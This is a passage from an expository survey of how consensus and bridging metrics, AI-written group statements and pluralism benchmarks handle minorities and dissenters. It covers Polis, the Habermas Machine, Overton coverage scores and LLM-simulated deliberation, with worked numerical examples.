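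Agreement still had an effect, since answers that took the reader's side scored about 0.27 higher than those that opposed it. It affected even ratings of fairness, which fell, though by no more than 2 per cent, when a balanced answer replaced one on the reader's side. Stray and colleagues present this as a sign that balance lowers ratings only slightly, but it also means that people thought an answer giving only their own side was at least as fair as one giving both.

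The correlations may also depend on which answers people saw. Approval and inclusion could be correlated across one-sided and balanced answers but not hold together for an empty one, which many people might approve of without finding their view in it. If so, training a chatbot on approval would reward empty answers more than training it on inclusion would.

### Counting the views an answer covers

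Overton pluralism judges an answer by whether it contains the full range of reasonable views, rather than by whether people approve of it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from two other kinds of pluralism, one in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request and one in which it gives various answers in proportion to how many people hold them. Developers can train models for this coverage as well as measure it, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

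Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well the answer represents their perspective. Then:

coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints in the window

A model's overall score is its average coverage across all the questions. The gun control example has six viewpoints. An answer that covered the one held by 61 per cent of participants and another held by 5 per cent would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants would raise the score to about 0.66.

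The study asked 1,208 Americans to rate answers from eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 60 questions. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to about 0.4. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered no viewpoint.

Coverage should discourage vague answers, since an answer that commits to nothing is unlikely to make anyone feel well represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a generic centrist answer can look neutral while omitting minority views. In their data, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that seemed more politically slanted in an earlier study by Westwood and colleagues, with a correlation of −0.41. But the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

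Coverage scores don't penalize long answers. Stray and colleagues note that adding a perspective always improves the score, even though it may make the answer harder to read or lose another group's approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. It recommends checking whether the views are well founded as well as how many there are.

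### Who decides what is in the window?

Calculating a coverage score requires a list of reasonable views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition from earlier work, which counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The two tests can give different results. Many people might agree with a conspiracy theory that has no evidence behind it, while a new proposal from a few economists might have suggestive evidence but little public support.

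The benchmark identified the viewpoints by grouping participants according to how they voted on one another's statements, using a method adapted from Polis. The software tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five people and kept the settings that separated the groups most clearly. This produced 17 viewpoints on cutting police funding, 6 on guns and 3 on transgender rights.

Those numbers depend heavily on the settings. Each question had about 60 participants, so the 17 groups on police funding averaged between three and four people each. On gay conversion therapy, several models covered 2 of 13 viewpoints, and 82 per cent of participants held one of those two. The other 18 per cent, about 11 people, held the remaining 11 viewpoints, so most of these probably had only one person each. If a group had needed at least five people, those could not have counted as separate viewpoints, and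 the same answers would have scored far higher than 0.15.

The choice of questions also shapes the result. Poole-Dayan and colleagues began with 30 political questions and kept 15, dropping those that people nearly all agreed on, were mostly neutral about or considered unimportant. That makes sense for a test of disagreement, but it would exclude a practice that almost everyone accepts, however unjust. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing measures more generally because they don't address which topics fall outside a model's window or what follows from leaving them out.

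A coverage score still penalizes unpopular reforms less than a consensus target does. In Switzerland in 1959, women's suffrage had too little support among men to do well under the minimum rule, but an answer would have needed to include the idea to earn full coverage. Reforms have less protection at an earlier stage, when very few people support them. If only one person in a hundred holds a view, there is a 55 per cent chance that a random sample of 60 people will include nobody who holds it, and a model could then get a perfect score without mentioning it.

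## How minorities are counted, overprotected or lost

Even when members of a small group take part in a consultation, their influence depends on how the system counts them. Suppose a town consults 1,000 residents about its bilingual street signs. One language belongs to 900 of the residents and the other to the remaining 100.

- **A small named side.** If the organisers treat the two language groups as the sides, the approval rate of the 100 counts for as much as that of the 900.
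- **An unlisted minority.** If the sides are left and right, the 100 still share an interest in the signs, but the system doesn't treat them as a group. Some vote on the left and some on the right.
- **A dissenter.** A member of the smaller language group who would prefer signs in one language disagrees with most of their own side. Dissenters may have nothing else in common with one another.

The common criticism that consensus targets serve the majority's comfort is a reasonable worry about unlisted minorities and some dissenters, but it is wrong about small named sides.

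### How a tenth of the people can stop the rest

Suppose the two sides are the language groups, and all 900 people in one group want to remove the second language while all 100 in the other want to keep it. Removing it has 90 per cent support but scores 0 under both the minimum rule and the product rule. A proposal for larger lettering that half of each group likes would score 0.50 under the minimum rule and 0.25 under the product rule, so it would beat removal under both.

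The 100 can veto proposals on every subject, even those that barely affect them. If the 900 want a new hospital and the 100 dislike its planned car park, the hospital scores 0 too. If the town changes nothing until a proposal passes, the veto also protects whatever the town has now.

Polis adds extra votes before calculating each group's agreement rate, which weakens the veto of very small groups. A group of three people who all disagree gets a rate of 0.20 instead of 0. For a group of 100, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

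The minimum and product rules also treat a smaller side's support differently. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with sides of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people approve of a statement. The table compares two ways of dividing those 60 between the sides.

| Approvers, side of 70 | Approvers, side of 30 | Minimum rule | Product rule | Pairs of approvers from opposite sides |
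|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 756 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 900 |

The minimum rule scores highest when both sides approve at the same rate. The product rule scores highest when equal numbers of people on each side approve, which also produces the most pairs of approvers from opposite sides. In this example, the product rule prefers a statement that everyone on the smaller side accepts but most of the larger side doesn't.

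### Who gets to be a side

A group therefore gains a lot from being listed as a separate side. The organisers of the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues on Remesh did this for Palestinian citizens of Israel. If they had listed only Israelis and Palestinians, that group would have been a minority within one side or split between the two.

When software sorts participants into groups, its settings limit how many groups there can be. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that Polis divides participants into two to five groups. Even a conversation with 10,000 participants can't have a sixth group, however distinct its members' interests are. Polis also starts each new grouping from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect who is grouped together.

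The clustering method can represent dissenters poorly. It assigns everyone to a group in a way that keeps the total squared distance from the group centres small, so it may fit a few people badly if it fits the rest well. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that some participants can end up far from the centre of their own group, and suggests looking to "fair clustering" algorithms, which are designed to find groups that represent their members fairly.

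But a consensus target gives some dissenters more influence. Suppose all 50 people on the left and 5 of the 50 on the right support stricter gun control. The minimum score is 0.10. One more supporter on the right would raise it to 0.12, while the plain average would rise only from 0.55 to 0.56. Dissenters who agree with the other side have this advantage because they make a bridging score possible, but those who reject what both sides accept do not.

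Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that the smallest language communities lose notes because they have too few raters to supply approval from both ends of the axis, not because anything in the Community Notes rule discriminates against them. They recommend recruiting more raters in those languages and, where the pool is still too small, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

### How an unlisted minority disappears

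An unlisted minority can lose even if all its members vote. Suppose a town consults 100 residents, 50 on the left and 50 on the right. Ten of them, five on each side, belong to a religious minority whose day of rest is Saturday. They vote on two statements:

- **Statement X** says that all shops should close on Sundays. The other 90 residents approve. None of the minority do, because their shops would have to close for two days a week.
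- **Statement Y** says that workers should be able to choose which religious holidays they take off. All ten members of the minority approve, and so do 27 of the other 45 people on each side.

| Sides that the system counts | X, minimum rule | Y, minimum rule | X, product rule | Y, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Left, right and the minority | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

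With two sides, X wins comfortably. With the minority as a third side, X has no chance. Nobody has changed their mind.

A plain average would also choose X, by 90 per cent to 64, so the consensus target didn't create the problem, though it doesn't correct it. The target may also make the result harder to challenge, since a statement with 90 per cent approval on both left and right looks like common ground for the whole town.

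For these two statements, the minority would have to make up about 29 per cent of each side for Y to win. Concentrating the minority on one side wouldn't help much. If all ten were on the left, X would still win under the minimum rule, by 0.80 to 0.60.

### Prejudice that left and right share

The residents who support Sunday closing may just like quiet Sundays, but the scores would be the same if they disliked the minority. If X were instead a statement that the minority's children should attend separate schools, and the same 90 people approved, it would still score 0.90. Because of shared prejudices like this, Ovadya and Thorburn say that bridging may be "too neutral" a goal and that designers may need to limit which kinds of bridging a system encourages. They also note that bridging one divide can make another worse. Here, left and right might trust each other more after agreeing about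 the minority.

If every group that objects counted as a side, some reasonable rules would be rejected because the people they restrain don't like them. Suppose the ten objectors are landlords, and X says that landlords must repair broken heating within a week. The votes could be exactly the same as before, so we can't use approval rates to decide which minority deserves protection.

A longer list of groups can still miss people who belong to two groups at once. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call this problem fairness gerrymandering. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) describes how a system can treat each listed group fairly while treating people at their intersection unfairly. Suppose a town has two ethnic groups, A and B, each with 25 men and 25 women. If the men in A and the women in B approve of a statement, and nobody else does, its approval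 rate is 0.50 among men, women, A and B, but zero among women in A.

Listing all four combinations would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, with an average of about three people in each if 100 take part. If each combination counted as a side, the minimum rule would let the few people in any one of them veto a proposal.

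### Using every statement as a divide

Blair and colleagues have a different answer. They think that Polis and Remesh rely too heavily on one way of dividing people, which can miss important splits in the population. They propose using the votes on every statement as a separate divide:

1. Take one statement and divide the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't.
2. Score the statement under review by how well it does in both groups.
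3. Repeat this for every statement in the consultation and average the scores.

They prove that a scoring method must have this form if it treats all participants alike, gives the same score when every participant is duplicated, and gives a weighted average when two sets of statements are combined.

Their main proposal for the second step is a score called pairwise disagreement:

score = 4 × (share of people who approve of both statements) × (share who approve of the one under review but not the other)

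Averaging this over all the statements is equivalent to taking every pair of people who approve of the statement under review and counting how often the two disagree on the others. A statement scores well if many people approve of it and those people usually disagree with each other on other statements.

The score depends only on who approves. If 30 people in each of two groups approve, the score is the same whether the other 40 all belong to one group or are split evenly between the two. Blair and colleagues leave open which is worse. They cite research arguing that a large, united group of dissatisfied people should have a veto, but their score doesn't give them one.

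Designers who want equal approval rates instead can use a family of scores that ranges from the plain average to the minimum rule. These scores are also averaged over all the divides.

### Does averaging save the minority?

In the town with the religious minority, suppose every other statement in the consultation divides residents either left against right or the minority against everyone else. For a left-right divide, X gets a pairwise disagreement score of 0.81 and Y gets 0.41. For a divide between the minority and everyone else, X gets 0 and Y gets 0.22. Their average scores depend on how common each type of divide is.

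| Share of statements that set the minority apart | X, pairwise disagreement | Y, pairwise disagreement | X, averaged minimum | Y, averaged minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Y overtakes X under the averaged minimum rule when about 30 per cent of the statements set the minority apart, and under pairwise disagreement when about 65 per cent do. If the minority is a tenth of the town and a tenth of the statements concern its interests, X wins under both.

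Pairwise disagreement takes longer to favour Y because a small group forms few pairs with the rest of the town. Two groups of 50 form 2,500 pairs, but groups of 10 and 90 form only 900. Even a statement that everyone approved of would score 0.36 on the divide between the minority and the rest, compared with 1 on the left-right divide.

Averaging can protect an unlisted minority, but only if the consultation contains enough statements about what sets it apart. An organised group could try to ensure this by submitting dozens of them, but moderators could remove any they consider repetitive or off-topic. Blair and colleagues rely on contentious issues attracting more statements. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes and irrelevant comments, which would require someone to decide whether, for example, a complaint about Sunday closing is relevant.

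### What the experiments found

Blair and colleagues tested their scores on approval votes from the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections, in which people could approve of several candidates. In the 2007 data, both pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47 per cent approval, first of 12 candidates. Polis's method ranked him 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first, although her support was more concentrated.

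With one fixed set of groups, a broadly popular centrist came almost last, so a consensus target does not always favour the centre. The result can also depend heavily on how the software divides people into groups.

Missing votes affected some scores more than others. In a typical Polis dataset, only about 15 per cent of the possible votes exist, because few people vote on every statement. When Blair and colleagues hid votes from the French data, the new rankings stayed fairly stable, but the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. In simulations of how Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking at low voting rates tended to be negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data.

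When applied to a Polis consultation about Seattle's 15-dollar minimum wage, the pairwise disagreement score favoured a mild statement calling the wage "a good if imperfect start", which had 72 per cent approval. The averaged minimum favoured a much blunter statement, which said that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage and had 63 per cent approval.

None of these tests tracked whether a particular minority's views survived. They support the claim that using several divides is more reliable than using one, but not the claim that averaging protects small groups.

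### Giving every large enough group a statement

Another remedy is to choose a set of statements instead of a single winner, but choosing the most popular ones can still leave out a large part of the population. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a consultation in which 51 per cent of participants support one set of comments and 49 per cent support another. A list of the most popular comments would contain only those the 51 per cent support.

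A condition called justified representation can keep a minority from being left out. If the organisers choose *k* statements for *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement has a claim to be represented. With 100 people and 5 statements, the group needs at least 20 members. The software uses only people's approvals to find these groups, so a minority can qualify without anyone naming it.

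The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that one member of each such group approve of something on the list. Still, among people who agree on a statement, at most 19 can be left with nothing they approve of, because 20 such people would themselves form a group large enough for the guarantee to cover.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the statements as well as help choose them. For 100 people and 5 statements, the method looks for a statement that 20 people would rate highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement. Each statement has to express a whole viewpoint. Fish and colleagues warn that if people could add up partial agreement across several statements, the result would be a list of vague, inoffensive statements.

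Researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one clearly opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort but accepted legal abortion in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other Americans to rate the statements and assigned 20 people to each. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

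Some people would still have preferred a statement that wasn't on the list. Fish and colleagues compared their list with five statements that GPT-4o had written directly from the survey answers. The largest group that preferred the same alternative to the statement they were assigned had five members. All five said that the alternative, which called for abortion to be a crime in every case, captured their view exceptionally well. A group needed 20 members to claim a place on the list.

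### Representation in a comment section

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to online comments. It points out that ranking by approval across divides can leave each side without the posts it cares about most. In a basketball forum for Celtics and Knicks fans, the posts that appeal to both groups might all be about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams.

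Their method chooses the highest-scoring set of comments that satisfies justified representation. They tested it on two Remesh sessions about campus protests, each with around 300 participants. They selected eight comments for each of ten questions, so a group needed about 38 people to qualify for representation. The minimum rule used three sides: left, centre and right. The table shows how many participants approved of none of the chosen comments.

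| How the software scored comments | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Minimum rule | 15% | 4% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% |

The minimum rule left out slightly fewer people than a simple count of approvals, which is modest evidence against the claim that it is especially bad for minorities. But it met the condition on only half of the ten questions. The classifier, which detects qualities such as curiosity and reasoning in the text, met it on all ten without extra help.

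Adding the representation condition reduced the minimum-rule score of the chosen comments by only about 6 per cent. In theory it could have cut the score to an eighth, but in practice one or two comments were enough to satisfy the condition, so the rest could be chosen for their scores alone. The test reranked old comments using votes that were mostly predicted by software, so a live trial might give different results.

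In the town with the religious minority, the length of the list would determine whether the ten members were guaranteed representation. With five statements, a group needs 20 people to qualify, so the minority gets no guarantee. A list of ten statements lowers the requirement to ten people. If the system has to give a single answer, as a chatbot often does, a group would need to include everyone.

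Including a minority's statement on the list also doesn't remove any other statements. The minority's statement about holidays could appear just below a popular proposal to close its shops on Sundays.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

When only one statement can win, a group may care more about stopping the worst statement than about promoting its favourite. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes giving every group a veto in proportion to its size, based on an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 30 per cent of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70 per cent of the possible statements. For a group with 10 per cent of the people, the alternatives must make up more than 90 per cent.

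This would keep the small named side from having too much power. The 100 residents who disliked the hospital car park could block the hospital only if it was among the proposals they liked least. The veto would also help groups that nobody had listed, because any set of people can use it.

The protection is narrow, though. Suppose the town has 20 candidate statements about shops and holidays, all equally likely to come up. If all ten members of the minority rank Sunday closing last, they prefer 95 per cent of the statements to it and can block it. If they rank one other statement lower, they prefer only 90 per cent, which isn't quite enough to block it.

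One simple way to choose a winning statement is to have a language model write a number of statements, then ask randomly chosen people, one at a time, to strike out the one they like least until only one is left. With enough statements and people, the winner is very likely to be one that no group could block, apart from a small margin of error.

The paper tested a related procedure on 100 simulated people and 100 statements for each of six topics. It measured how much stricter the veto requirements would have to be before no group could block the winner, so lower scores are better. On abortion, the veto procedure averaged 0.0008, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, averaged 0.0108. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes averaged 0.0865, which was worse than the 0.0609 average for choosing at random. A language model played all the voters, so these figures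 are better evidence about the voting rules than about whether real minorities would be satisfied.

### When most statements are hostile

The same paper gives an example of how the veto could protect a minority. In it, a language model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers an insult, the Schulze method would choose the insult. Under the proportional veto, a minority with more than 1 per cent of the population can block the insult.

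But if 15 per cent of the statements were insults, a minority with 10 per cent of the population could block only about two thirds of them without help from other people, even if its members agreed on which were worst. The veto therefore offers less protection as hostility becomes more common. If the model writes statements by imitating randomly chosen members of the population, as it did in the experiments, a prejudice that many people share will appear in many of the statements.

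The paper acknowledges that the choice of candidate statements is crucial and says the statements should come from a source that voters broadly accept. A prejudiced majority and the minority it dislikes may not accept the same source.

### Protection that doesn't depend on numbers

Neither remedy protects a group below its threshold, because both base a group's claim on its size. In a consultation with 100 people and five statements, a group of 19 is not guaranteed a place. With a proportional veto and 100 equally likely statements, a single dissenter can't block even the worst one. New ideas face the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that niche statements may express minority views or disruptive new ideas, and that a democratic discussion arguably needs both.

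Lowering the threshold would protect smaller groups, but it would also give more power to groups with weak objections, such as the landlords who don't want to repair the heating. Each group could instead have a chatbot trained on its own values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of protection as unsolved, partly because separate models could make their users easier to manipulate. A separate chatbot also wouldn't help a shopkeeper who had to obey the Sunday closing law.

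A guarantee of rights excludes certain outcomes before anyone counts approvals, so it protects a group of one as much as a group of 30. In 1990, Switzerland's federal court gave women in Appenzell Innerrhoden the vote even though most of the men there had voted against it. The organizers of a consultation could similarly refuse to rank any statement that would take away a resident's vote.

How well a right protects the minority depends on its wording. A rule against statements that single out a religion would exclude separate schools for the minority's children, but not Sunday closing, which formally applies to everyone. To exclude that, the minority would need a right to keep its own day of rest. The other residents might reasonably ask who decided to treat this as a right but not their quiet Sundays.

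*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report what their safety rules exclude, who wrote them, and whether they suppress some populations more than others. A rule can do this in practice even when everyone agrees with it. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that software for detecting uncivil comments was more likely to flag comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism. A filter meant to protect a minority from insults could therefore remove that minority's complaints about those insults.

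## Whether AI-written consensus statements leave out dissenters

If the software that writes the statements leaves out a dissenter's view, nobody can vote for it. Participants in a Polis consultation write the statements themselves, so anyone with an unusual opinion can at least submit it. When a language model writes one statement for the whole group, dissenters depend on the model to take account of what they wrote.

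### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine, which writes such statements, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that people would reach agreement if they could deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question:

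1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and chose a winner. The system repeated this to produce several statements, which the people then ranked themselves.
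5. Each person privately wrote a critique of the statement that came first.
6. The model used the critiques to write revised statements. The group ranked those too, then chose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. If one draft would beat every other draft in a straight vote, it wins. Suppose three people in a group of five want to lower the voting age to 16 and two don't. The three rank a draft supporting the change first, a compromise second and a draft opposing the change last, while the other two rank them in the opposite order. The supporting draft wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. If the two camps were the sides and everyone found the compromise acceptable, the minimum rule would choose the compromise.

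The Habermas Machine aims at agreement, but its voting rule doesn't target consensus. Most of the protection for dissenters has to come from the drafts and the critiques.

### The comparison with human mediators

In 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues picked one member at random to mediate. These mediators were amateurs with some training, and they could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Neither they nor the machine received critiques in this experiment. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

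A separate panel of 155 readers judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by a person. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The greater popularity of the machine's statements is therefore not evidence that they represent dissenters better.

### How much weight the minority received

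Tessler and colleagues also measured how much minority opinions influenced the group statements. They used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from disagreeing to agreeing with a proposal, then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the statement's position.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. On a line with the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 1, the critiques would have moved the statement from 0.29 to 0.36, which is closer to the minority than before but still closer to the majority overall.

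This is good evidence against the charge that the machine simply ignores dissenters. But "minority" here means the less popular side of a small group, often two people out of five. A view held by one person in a hundred would be absent from about 95 per cent of groups of five. The line is also a rough measure, since the positions of people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they reported in a survey.

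The larger problem is that the weight measures the text, not how dissenters react to it. Suppose four people want the voting age to be 16, and the fifth objects that 16-year-olds know too little about politics.

| Group statement | Mentions the objection | Objector might endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| We support votes at 16. | No | No |
| We support votes at 16, although one of us thinks 16-year-olds know too little about politics. | Yes | Probably not |
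| Schools should teach politics for two years before Parliament considers votes at 16. | No | Yes |
| We disagree about votes at 16, but we all want schools to teach more politics. | Yes | Yes |

The second statement might get a higher minority weight than the first, although both recommend the same thing. The third never mentions the objection but recommends something to address it. Researchers can only find out whether dissenters accept a statement by asking them.

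### Did the dissenters come round?

People preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions based on their critiques above new statements that ignored the critiques, so the critiques improved the text. But these figures combine everyone in the group, so they mostly reflect the majority's preferences.

Opinions also moved, and the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in one set of experiments, with similar results in the others. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. People in the minority seem to have switched more readily, because the majority had more members to lose and the minority should have grown more often if everyone had been equally likely to switch.

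Participants who moved towards the majority may have found the group's statement persuasive, or they may have given way because it was presented as everyone's view. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved further towards the majority when they saw more statements leaning that way. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. In a third of the discussions, participants said at the end that their original opinion still expressed their view best.

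Opinion sometimes moved away from existing policy. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions about Brexit didn't change.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a forerunner of the Habermas Machine and sometimes secretly withheld some members' opinions from it when it wrote a group's statement. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This suggests that the statements were not just platitudes, which should have pleased the excluded members as much as anyone else.

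Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing the draft that the most dissenting member would like best, according to the model's predictions, but this made no clear difference. One possible reason is that drafts by the same model are often alike, so it hardly matters how the system chooses between them.

### Summarizing a thousand opinions

Both experiments used small groups and language models that are now several generations old. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on much larger collections of opinions. To study minority opinions, it collected 1,000 responses from Americans to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Each model summarized all 1,000 responses to each question, and the study compared how well the summaries represented minority opinions with how well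 they represented the rest.

The study identified minority opinions in two ways. It asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes. It also used software to look for texts that were unusual compared with others on the same side or the same theme, and selected about a tenth of them.

| How the study defined a minority opinion | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
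|---|---|---|
| The writer thought most Americans disagreed | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the text unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and one step on the five-point scale that human readers used is worth 0.125, so the largest gap is nearly two thirds of a step and the smallest is about a sixth. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions under the first definition, and most did under the second. When the study picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

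The two definitions identified mostly different people, and neither quite matches what critics of consensus targets have in mind. One person who felt outnumbered had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is not a rare opinion. The software picked out someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably omit. Leaving out the person who thought that tariffs were restarting conversations about race would be more worrying, since few others would make that argument.

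A model, not members of the minority, rated these summaries. It was trained on 3,600 human judgements to predict how well each summary represented each opinion. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with those of human readers, much higher than for the general-purpose models the study tried as judges, but this still leaves plenty of room for error.

The models were also only summarizing, so a consensus target can't have caused the gap. But the gap does mean that a system might start with a draft that already underrepresents unusual views, before anyone tries to make it popular. Giving the models more material is unlikely to solve this, since the average quality of summaries in the study's main tests stopped improving after about 100 opinions.

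### When models replace the people

The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to choose which statements people see, but people still have the final vote. Replacing the participants with language models throughout would be cheaper. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested how closely such groups resemble real ones.

The human groups had worked on a well-known logic puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "every vowel has an even number on its back." The correct choice is the cards showing vowels or odd numbers, but most people get it wrong at first. Shao took 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle online and replaced each person with a copy of a DeepSeek model, which started from that person's original answer.

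Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85 per cent of the time in the model's chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups in that mode agreed on a wrong answer.

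Only 35 per cent of the simulated participants in chat mode and 17 per cent in reasoning mode kept their assigned answer throughout. When Shao hid participants' messages from one another, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 per cent in reasoning mode.

A consultation that tested a draft on simulated groups like these would find unanimous support in at least 34 more groups out of every 100 than it would with real people. It might also miss a critique that a real dissenter would have written and that would have improved the draft, because the simulated dissenter has already changed its answer. Running the simulation more often wouldn't help, because the errors mostly go in the same direction.

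Political questions may be different, since they have no agreed right answer. In a much smaller test, Shao simulated five groups of students who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the simulated students changed their opinions less than the real ones had. A test with only 20 students can't show what usually happens, but it suggests that designers can't correct simulated agreement by subtracting a fixed amount.

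The results are also less of a problem for the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings, because the model that produces these rankings doesn't simulate a discussion. It could still wrongly predict what a dissenter would accept, but the real person votes later.

### Writing for the least satisfied person

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to protect dissenters while the model is still writing. They apply something like the minimum rule to each choice of words, whereas most systems finish several drafts and then choose one.

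A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Blair and Larson make one copy of the model for each participant and instruct it to write only from that person's point of view. They score how well a statement suits each participant by how likely that person's copy would be to write it. The method then looks for the statement whose lowest score is as high as possible.

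Choosing the best next word at each step can produce evasive text, because a noncommittal word is often the safest choice. Blair and Larson therefore tried two methods that look further ahead. One evaluates the next few words before choosing each word. The other, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished statements and extends them all.

They tested the methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The table gives the perplexity for the participant whom each statement suited least. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the participant's copy would be choosing from at each step, so a lower figure means a better fit.

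| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking a few words ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas procedure with a newer model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The comparison in the table favors the two new methods because they optimize directly for the score shown. The original Habermas Machine is also at a disadvantage because a different model wrote its statements. In another set of tests, Blair and Larson asked GPT-4.1 to rank the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant. The best method was to write 50 complete drafts and keep the one with the best score for the worst-off participant. This method's worst rank for any participant averaged 3.33 out of 6, compared with 5.07 for beam search and 5.40 for the Habermas procedure.

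No people rated these statements, and some participants might have rejected them. In one example, five participants had answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" One said yes without reservation, and another said yes in comparison with earlier periods. The beam search statement began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which the first of these participants seems unlikely to endorse.

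A predictable sentence can get a good score even if the participant disagrees with it, because the score measures how likely the words are. Blair and Larson compared a similar score with people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a rather low correlation, although it improved when the model was given more of each person's opinion.

The original Habermas Machine made a different mistake on the same question by presenting one person's view as the group's. Its statement included a complaint about "the loud voices of minority groups". Only one of the five had mentioned this, and the other four might well have objected to it.

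Blair and Larson also describe choosing a statement at random as a way to share influence without writing a compromise. If 80 people want one statement, 20 want another and neither group sees any value in the other's, their method would pick the first with a probability of 80 per cent and the second with 20 per cent. This might suit a forum that publishes a new statement every day, but it would be a poor way to make a single decision, such as setting the voting age.

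### Is agreement the right goal?

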